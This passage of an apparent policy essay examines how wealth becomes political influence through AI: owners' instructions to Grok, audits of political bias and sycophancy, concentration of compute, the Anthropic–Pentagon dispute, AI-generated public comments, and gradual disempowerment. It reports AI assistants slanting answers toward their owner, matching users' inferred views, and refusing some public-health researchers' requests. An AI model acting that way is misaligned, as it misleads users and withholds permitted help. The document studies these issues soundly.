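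Defaults are the main difficulty. If three-quarters of users keep the default, the owner's ranking will still reach most of them, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that leaving it later may not undo its effects. A law could require new users to choose a ranking from a list before they see any feed. Outside services would also need data about users and their friends, which creates a privacy risk, and income, which might come from people with political aims.

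For assistants, a milder rule would make companies publish their instructions on political topics. The Times could test Grok as it did because it had the old system prompts. But published instructions can reveal very little. Grok 4's, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), tell it to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tries to force a partisan answer, and almost any company would say the same. Published instructions also don't show what training has done. AiNews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that users caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's posts before it answered, and that some suspected training or unpublished instructions were the cause.

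Testing the answers is therefore more informative than reading the rules, but the tests have to cover different kinds of user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that hinting that the person asking was a conservative reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats' views by 28 to 62 percentage points in six models. The results of an ordinary questionnaire thus depend partly on who the model infers is asking. Timoneda avoided this problem by randomly assigning political identities to the scripted users in 7,500 conversations. He kept his conversations with Grok 3, but nobody outside the company can now query that model, so a disclosure law should also require companies to keep old versions available to auditors.

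### Who judges neutrality?

A law requiring platforms and assistants to be politically neutral would face the objection, raised by Aldahoul and colleagues, that political neutrality is not well defined. Timoneda's results on abortion illustrate the problem. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude refused 97% of the time, except with strong conservatives, with whom it took a position 35% of the time. Grok 4.3 also mostly refused, but when it did take a position with conservatives, it usually agreed with them. An auditor who counted each refusal as a middling answer would rate all three as centrist.

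Some questions should not get a balanced answer. On climate change, Grok's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed no opinion, but 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. Most people would call the drop a fault. Whoever enforces a neutrality rule therefore has to decide which questions are settled.

If AI assistants must be neutral, the government may be the one to decide what counts as neutral, and it has more at stake in that decision than anyone else. From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. The journalist Fred Friendly later reported that Democrats had used it in the 1960s to harass right-wing radio stations with complaints. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral".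 The same order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A president who tried to use licence reviews to punish ABC for its jokes would have an even more useful tool in a duty of neutrality that covered every AI assistant in the country.

An independent body would be safer, though Hungary's experience with media regulation shows that a determined government can capture one. A narrower duty would leave regulators and courts less to decide. The law could forbid owners to favour themselves by boosting their own posts, protecting their businesses from criticism, or helping the candidates they fund. Courts could enforce this rule without having to define neutrality, and the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk from criticism would have broken it.

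An owner who used training to slant all of an AI's output slightly would be much harder to catch. Koch and Posztos's study of Grokipedia shows how an auditor might look for favouritism. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it had not. With so few politicians, they could rule out strong favouritism but not a slight slant.

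## When the advantage is computing power

Every answer from an AI assistant uses computing power, usually called compute, which consists of specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. Several leading assistants run on compute that their makers rent from others. The owners have an advantage over those makers, and over every hospital, ministry and newsroom that comes to rely on the assistants.

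### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google's share at about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, with about three-quarters of that on chips Google designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

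The biggest users of AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore rents computing power to a company whose Claude models compete with its own Gemini models. The companies that rent out chips do not depend on these two customers alone, since Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

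All these figures are rough. They come from company statements, analysts' reports and modelling, and the range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million chips.

The markets that supply data centre owners are much more concentrated. Akimitsu compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

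| Step in the supply chain | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Nvidia also took 83% of the money spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Microsoft may have a lot of power over the customers who rent its computing capacity, but it still has to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

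### Easier to find than money

Compute is much harder to hide than a political gift, which a donor can split among relatives or send through a friendly non-profit. Akimitsu cites a 2024 argument by Girish Sastry and colleagues that governments can regulate compute unusually well because they can detect it, count it and keep people from getting it, and because few companies make it.

OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as 1.5 million American homes, which is too much to hide from a power company. Chips are also physical objects that only one customer can use at a time, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. Because few factories make the best chips, a government with influence over those factories can control who gets them. The United States has tried to restrict China's access this way since 2022.

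Counting chips has limits. An inspector can see how many chips a building holds, but not whether they are being used to search for new drugs or write propaganda. A customer can hide its total use by renting from several clouds or through a company set up for the purpose, and Epoch AI's estimates leave out smuggled chips. Compute is easy to withhold, which lets governments restrict companies' access but also lets companies that own chips deny them to governments.

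### Influence without a purchase

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why business can have influence without asking for anything. Market societies leave most decisions about jobs, investment and technology to private companies. Voters blame the government when those decisions turn out badly, but the government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to persuade them. Officials therefore listen to business leaders more carefully than to other people, and offer them tax relief and helpful rules. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and distinguished it from the influence companies gain through lobbying or elections. "The Market as Prison" (1982) adds that companies need not threaten anybody, because they respond to an unwelcome law by investing less, and legislators who expect this may drop it.

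Another political scientist, David Vogel, replied that American companies had lost a series of fights over pollution and product safety in the decade before Lindblom's book appeared. Those losses undercut any claim that business always wins, but officials may still give way when they badly want investment that can easily go elsewhere.

A company planning a data centre can choose among many sites, which gives it bargaining power over governments. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's auditors reported in 2024 that this had saved the companies $928 million in one year. Once a data centre is built, the state's bargaining position improves because the company can't move the building. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in mines and oil fields half a century ago. But AI chips go out of date within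 a few years, and an owner who dislikes a new tax can choose not to replace them.

Scarce electricity also strengthens a region's bargaining position. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, while data centres' share of US electricity could rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. A county with spare power can therefore ask for more than promises of construction work.

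Countries can depend on each other in a similar way. Albert Hirschman, who had fled Nazi Germany, drew on its trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to argue that a state gains power over a trading partner when the partner would suffer much more if trade stopped. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for only a percent or two of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Germany had encouraged this dependence by paying generous prices, which gave Bulgarian farmers good reason to welcome it.

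A public health service that keeps its records and booking systems with one cloud company is in a similar position. If it spends $300 million a year with a company that earns $100 billion, a break would cost the company 0.3% of its revenue, while the health service would lose access to its patients' files. Hirschman's reasoning suggests measuring the company's influence by comparing these two losses, and that the service could gain more by becoming able to leave than by negotiating a lower price.

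Akimitsu gives a reason to worry more about being refused an input than about its price. When an input is a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price has little effect on the total. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1 per cent. But a chipmaker that can't get any gallium may be unable to make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

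Cloud companies have refused customers too. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular on the American right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Parler went offline for weeks. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people approved of one or both decisions, but neither company needed anyone outside it to agree.

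### From technical skill to public policy

*Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) uses Walzer's theory to explain what is wrong when a technology company gains this kind of influence. It proposes adding a "sphere of the digital" to Walzer's list, where the goods are digital products and expertise and should be held on merit. A company that makes better software than its rivals therefore deserves its lead. But hospitals, schools and governments now want digital solutions to almost everything, so digital expertise has become what Walzer calls a dominant good. Its holders' legitimate advantage becomes illegitimate when it gives them a say over medicine or teaching, where they have no training and aren't accountable to patients or parents.

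The main example in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) dates from April 2020, when governments wanted phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Some health authorities preferred a centralised system, which would send contact data to a public server and help epidemiologists follow the outbreak. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all the world's smartphones, offered a tool that kept the matching on people's phones. Apps without the tool struggled to run in the background on iPhones. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight that spring and abandoned it in June. Almost every country that built a contact-tracing app eventually used the companies' system, and Sharon concludes that the companies had determined part of global public health policy.

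Many privacy experts thought the companies had made the better choice. Sharon's point still holds, because it is about who should decide. She and her colleagues even think the privacy protections helped the companies get involved, because a debate about data protection gave nobody a reason to object.

Sharon doubts that it is enough to guard the border between the market and the rest of life, as many critics of technology companies propose. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company made no money from ResearchKit, its software for running medical studies on iPhones. He may have had other commercial reasons for offering it, but a rule against profit would not cover a company that gives its tools away and still shapes what researchers can study. Doctors and officials also invite the companies in, often because they need the help. Sharon adds that some crossings between spheres may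 be beneficial. She therefore wants people to examine which values a company brings into medicine and which it pushes out. She considers technical expertise the most dangerous of the advantages now crossing into other spheres.

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology may be less a separate sphere than a layer beneath all the spheres. That doubt seems justified for compute. Like electricity, compute has uses everywhere, so its presence in a hospital cannot show that anyone has wrongly crossed from one sphere into another. Waldron made the same point about money. Merit is also a weak explanation of who owns a quarter of the world's AI chips, because buying them takes a great deal of capital. Sharon's argument works better with the narrower test of whether the hospital can overrule its supplier on a medical question and still keep its computers running.

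### Which barriers reach dependence?

Limits on donations would have made no difference to the contact-tracing decision, because Apple and Google did not need to pay a health minister. A register of lobbyists would have recorded meetings in which ministers asked the companies for help. Both measures still matter for AI companies' ordinary lobbying.

A cap on the share of compute that one company may own would be easy to check, for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give. A cap of 20% would force Google to sell some of its chips. It would not affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which own almost no chips, so legislators would have to decide whether to limit ownership or use. A cap also would not help a health service that had tied its systems to a company with 5% of the market.

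Competition law has the same weakness. If Google owns 25% of AI compute and the other four large owners divide their 46% equally, the index comes to about 1,150, well below the official threshold. Ten clouds with equal shares would score 1,000, even if customers needed years of work to leave any of them. Akimitsu also argues that competition authorities cannot act on the most concentrated steps, because these are under foreign or state control. This is true of Chinese gallium, but Nvidia is an American company, and American authorities could investigate it now.

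A duty to serve all customers would directly limit a company's power to refuse service. For centuries, English and American law has required innkeepers and carriers to accept anyone who can pay and behaves lawfully, and later laws imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. A cloud company under such a duty could not have dropped Parler merely because it disliked what users posted, though it could still have enforced a neutral rule against incitement. The duty would also stop refusals that its supporters admire. Microsoft, for example, might have had to keep serving the Israeli unit unless a court found the surveillance unlawful.

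Separation would prohibit a company that owns essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that rely on it. In 1906 the US Congress, worried about railways that owned coal mines, barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or owned, except timber. A railway that sold coal had an incentive to give rival mines worse service. A similar rule today would make Google choose between renting out AI chips and building AI models.

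The railway rule also shows how such laws fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could carry coal from a separate mining company even if the railway owned shares in that company, and owners reorganised accordingly. Later rulings closed part of this gap. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a separation law that ignored shareholdings would miss much of today's industry. Separation removes a motive for favouritism, but a government that needed Google's cloud before the split would need the independent cloud company just as much afterwards.

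Public compute gives users an alternative to private suppliers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could not train a model to rival OpenAI's, but an emergency reserve needs much less computing power than that would take, because it only has to keep hospitals and tax offices working while they change suppliers. Rules that make switching easier would reduce the reserve a country needs. For instance, from January 2027 the European Union's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers to switch.

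### What the barriers would cost

Large data centres spread the cost of power equipment, staff and engineering over many chips, so dividing them up wastes money. Google designs its own chips and can plan them together with the models they will run, so separating the two businesses might make both worse. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and investors may hesitate to provide sums like that for infrastructure whose owners cannot choose their customers. Railways and power companies did attract investment under duties to serve, but regulators usually let them charge enough to earn a return, and nobody yet knows what a fair return is on a chip that may be out of date in four years.

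Those who see AI as a contest between the United States and China say that America should not break up its strongest companies. The evidence on this is mixed. Chinese organisations had about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but they released 79 of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, while American ones released 68. Chinese models also accounted for about two-thirds of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, though its customers may not be typical users. America's large share of the chips has evidently not kept its rivals far behind. One could conclude either that the United States cannot risk any loss of efficiency or that it can share out its compute without giving up much.

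Smaller countries such as Portugal or Kenya cannot shrink Amazon by law, so their realistic options are to buy from several suppliers, build some capacity of their own or join with neighbours. Hirschman's account implies that Bulgaria should have done roughly the same.

### When the state uses the same leverage

Each of these barriers gives more power to governments, which can abuse it. The main test case has become a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The facts come largely from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

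American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed many applications, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department said that no vendor should hold a veto over the armed forces, and that other companies had raised no such concerns. The department also feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate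 during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

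That last order mattered particularly because Anthropic rents its compute. Its main chip suppliers, Amazon and Google, both hold defence contracts. Read literally, the order would have required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, so the government could have deprived Anthropic of the machines it runs on without owning or seizing them.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not access its models once the department had installed them, and that the government had conceded they were no riskier than other "black box" AI. She thought it inconsistent for the government to call Anthropic a likely saboteur days after proposing to treat it as essential. Her order left the department free to buy from another company.

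On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Judge Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person". Two of the three judges held that the department could reasonably worry about how Anthropic had trained Claude and did not need to show bad intent. They also found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

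The two courts also interpreted one incident differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a public health agency, and the appeals judges counted this as evidence of unreliability. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive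 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because three times since 2018 it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive.

The department's complaint resembles Sharon's. A company good at building AI was using that skill to influence how a country fights, which voters had never asked it to do. But Anthropic had little power over the department. Hegseth had other vendors, and in June the department's chief technology officer said it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology. A supplier that declines a job and helps the customer find someone else is not exploiting dependence in Hirschman's sense. The department had much more power over Anthropic, because it could threaten the company's business with everyone else.

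The dispute affects how to design the barriers. A duty to serve that covered AI models as well as chips would amount to the "all lawful uses" clause, and no developer could refuse lawful surveillance work. A duty that covered only chips would leave developers that choice. It would also protect them, since Amazon and Google could not drop a lawful customer to please a minister. A government that owned public compute could cut off a critic directly, without ordering a company to do it. An independent body, such as a research council with fixed terms and published criteria, would therefore have to allocate time on the machines. All of these protections would still depend on how broadly legislators wrote the national security exception. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling may already let agencies use a law associated with hostile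 suppliers against American companies whose terms they dislike.

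## When the advantage is automated labour

Data centres increasingly do work that people used to do for pay or out of conviction. This automated labour could turn wealth into political influence in two ways. Its owner can buy letters, phone calls and legal drafting that once needed many willing people. Governments and employers may also come to need the rest of the population less, and so have less reason to listen to them. AI already does political work cheaply, but the second effect is a prediction about AI systems that are more capable and more widely used than today's.

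### When letters needed writers

Suppose a city council is considering a limit on rents, and all 200 members of a tenants' association write to it. The largest landlord can hire a lobbyist, but he cannot easily find 200 neighbours who sincerely agree with him. The need for willing people thus limits how far money can buy influence, though no legislature designed it to. Unions, churches and tenants have often relied on this limit, because their members' time was the one resource they had more of than the rich.

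The landlord can use an AI system to write 2,000 different letters in an afternoon, though he still needs names to put on them. The tenants can use the same system. But once both sides do, the councillors learn nothing from the number of letters, and they will probably rely more on people whose judgement they already know, including lobbyists and donors. Automated letter-writing could therefore favour the wealthy even if everyone had equal access to the tools.

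Automated drafting may have the opposite effect. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly give free labour to legislators who already agree with them. A company with AI systems could offer a legislator ten hours of work for each hour her staff spend on its cause. But her staff could use the same systems to work on school meals, which no company sponsors, and a public advocate with a small budget could draft amendments as fast as an industry's lawyers.

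### What campaign law counts

US federal law treats goods and services given to a campaign as in-kind contributions, valued at their normal price, but exempts the unpaid time of volunteers. A printer who gives a candidate $2,000 worth of leaflets has used more than half of his $3,500 limit for that election, but he can spend every weekend handing out leaflets without using any of it. The exemption does little harm when the volunteers are human, because a billionaire has no more hours in the day than anyone else, and if he pays other people to work for the campaign, their wages count as contributions.

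When Congress exempted volunteers, it did not consider workers that an owner can copy. An AI system is not an individual who volunteers, so the exemption does not obviously cover it. But in 2006 the Federal Election Commission also exempted individuals' unpaid political activity on the internet, including their use of computers and software, even when they coordinate with a candidate. Although the commissioners were thinking of bloggers, a supporter who set ten thousand AI agents to message voters could argue that he was one unpaid individual using software.

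Legislators could close this gap by treating AI work as a contribution in kind, but the price of that work is a poor measure of its value to a campaign. Holding 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would take human callers about 2,330 hours, worth roughly $46,700 at $20 an hour. If an AI system could do it for ten cents a conversation, the same work would count as a $1,000 contribution, and one supporter could give 35,000 conversations, counted as $3,500, without exceeding the contribution limit.

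Valuing AI work at human wages would be stricter, but it would put a value of $46,700 on work that cost a little-known candidate $1,000, while a rival's 233 volunteers, working ten hours each, would still count for nothing. It seems fairer to count AI work at cost, remove automated messages from the internet exemption, and require each message to identify its sponsor. Companies may not give anything to federal candidates, so a company that donated AI work it normally sells would already be breaking the law. None of this would limit groups that spend independently, since American courts let them spend as much as they like.

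### Letters to legislators

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested in 2020 whether legislators could tell machine-written letters from human ones, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

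Legislators answered machine-written letters only about two percentage points less often than human-written ones. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. Machine-written letters got slightly more replies on education, though that difference could be chance, and about four points fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some letters contained slips that a careful reader would notice, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

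A reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, and many offices answer almost everything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether machine-written letters change votes. Much better models have also long since replaced the one it tested, so legislators today would have fewer mistakes to help them spot a machine-written letter.

### What officials have found since

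Before language models, people who faked public comments had to reuse the same text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and received 21.7 million comments. An organised campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student who supported the rules sent 7 million with a simple script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect. Kreps and Kriner warn that language models can make every comment different.

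The best-known recent case is less clear than the headlines about it suggested. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm that also works for the parent company of the region's gas utility.

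The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) originally reported that CiviClick's platform had generated the emails. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, then told the newspaper that AI had not written this campaign's emails, though other clients were using it to write theirs. Citing confidentiality, he would not say how the company had produced the emails.

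According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, calls the three "a majority of respondents". That is true, but five replies cannot show how many of 20,000 emails were fake, and the agency drew no conclusion. Staff had other reasons for suspicion. One email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and messages from supposedly different people came from the same address.

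It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink boasted in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference". But according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and about 250 people had joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

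Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents denied sending emails that opposed clean air rules in their names. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Nobody has publicly established that AI wrote any of these messages, and using someone's name without permission does not require it.

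People can also inflate a count without AI. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Marcum and Haddad explain that the US government's main website for comments let anyone who attached a file claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and added that number to the public total. When they tested it, the count for one proposal jumped from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had written that 500,000 people commented on new rules for federal grants, when the real figure was about 164,000. In September 2026, the agency that runs the site removed the question that let people claim to represent others.

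Federal rules drew an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). Much of that growth came before ChatGPT existed, and most of the comments concern a few proposals on which campaigners mobilised supporters. Federal law requires agencies to consider what comments argue, but not how many they receive. For an agency that follows this rule, 20,000 detailed and slightly different comments are a bigger problem than 20,000 copies of one argument, because it must answer the significant points. An opponent could delay a rule simply by giving officials too much to read.

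### Checking that a person is there

California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, after it passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It also bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help them write, as long as they do not contact officials much more often than an ordinary person would.

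The exception for help with writing matters because AI has made it easier for individuals to take part, according to *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A cleaner who speaks little English, for example, can now use AI to send a clear objection to a planning application.

The law bans faking a person with AI, so if Clevinger is telling the truth about his letters, it would not have covered them even if every name was stolen. A ban on submitting comments in other people's names by any method would cover more of the harm, and violations would be easier to prove. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), the original bill also applied to the Political Reform Act of 1974, California's law on lobbying and campaign money. The final text does not, so it leaves open how those rules treat automated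 lobbying.

Agencies could require proof that each commenter is a real and distinct person. Under one proposal, a trusted office would give everyone a single digital credential. The holder could prove to a website that she had one without revealing her name, and the website could refuse a second comment from the same credential. The landlord would again have to find 2,000 people. But this would exclude anyone without a credential, and whoever issued credentials would gain power over who may speak. World, a company that issues them after scanning people's irises, was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI.

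Identity checks can also put off the people they are meant to protect. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that online comments opened planning decisions to carers, shift workers and disabled people, some of whom may not want to hand over personal data. A lighter option would be to email each commenter a link and count only confirmed comments. A forger could still create thousands of email addresses, but using real residents' names would no longer be enough.

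Labels are a weaker barrier because forgers will not use them. Software that detects machine-written text can't replace labels because it wrongly flags too many people. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, and the software judges nine in ten texts correctly, which is about the accuracy that Kreps and Kriner cite. It will flag 90 of the machine's comments and 90 written by people, so half of its flags will be wrong. Labels also don't show whether a comment is sincere, since a person may hold an opinion that a machine put into words.

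A limit on how often each person may contact officials would stop one owner from sending thousands of messages. But California's standard of "ordinary participation" is vague, and an agency could use it against a retired teacher who writes every week. A clearer rule would count only one comment per person on each proposal and not limit private letters.

Even perfect checks that commenters are real people would let through a campaign that recruits real people to comment. Clevinger says his company contacted more than half a million people. If 20,000 of them, about 4%, really did agree to send an email, every one would pass a test of personhood. A rich sponsor would still have chosen which opinion reached the board, as in the case of the heiress and the rivers. Klink has not said who paid. Agencies could require anyone who organises comments on a large scale to name the sponsor, which would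 help the board judge the emails whether or not AI wrote them.

### Why rulers need people

All these measures assume that officials want to hear from the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that advanced AI could weaken that motive. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), a series of essays. The argument has five steps:

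1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people's work.
2. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights.
3. AI systems could eventually do most of this work, and governments would be tempted to let them because rival states were doing so, because machines cost less, and because machines do not disobey.
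4. A government that can do without people's work loses less by ignoring their wishes.
5. Elections and legal protections could then continue in form while losing much of their effect, since the people who enforce them could no longer refuse orders, strike or withhold taxes.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The unions called a general strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and officials at the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, stopped by the people whose work he needed rather than by the constitution. If machines had run the trains, the ministries and the bank, his rule might have lasted longer.

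The argument applies to company owners as well as rulers. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and then move up the hierarchy, leaving owners with more income from AI and less reason to invest in workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the companies could use their growing profits to influence policy and culture in favour of further automation. This is the loop Zingales described, except that it also weakens the people who might break it.

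Rules that keep wealth from becoming political influence also depend on people to enforce them. An auditor has to open a candidate's accounts, a prosecutor has to bring the case, and a journalist has to report it. If automated systems do these jobs and the government or its wealthy allies control them, donation limits may remain law with nobody independent to enforce them.

For now, the third step is a forecast. Workers still receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has stayed fairly stable for a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporation tax supplied about 11%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress continues, voters might reserve some jobs for humans by law.

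### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine take their title from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be governed worse. A government that lives on oil money does not need to tax its citizens, so it can buy off or repress critics instead of bargaining with them. If governments could live on AI profits in the same way, the effects would be similar.

The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears in the same data when the years after the 1970s are analysed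 separately. By then, many governments had nationalised their oil and begun to keep most of the money.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI profits depends mainly on who collects them. Profits that flowed mainly to the state would free it from relying on taxpayers, while profits that stayed with a few companies would make the state depend on those companies. The second case is closer to Lindblom's account of business than to Saudi Arabia.

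Some countries have depended heavily on such income and remained democratic. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Botswana has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds have supplied about a third of the government's revenue. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Venezuela, however, was a stable democracy with oil for decades before it became an autocracy.

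These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. They are less reassuring about AI, because oil revenue can replace taxes but not workers. Norway's government still needs police officers and nurses, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes. No country has yet had a government that needed neither its people's money nor their labour.

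### Votes that do not rest on work

One reply to the leverage argument is that citizens can vote whether or not their labour is needed. Governments treat pensioners with great care because they vote in large numbers, even though they cannot strike and they pay less tax than workers. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, and few politicians dare to propose ending this.

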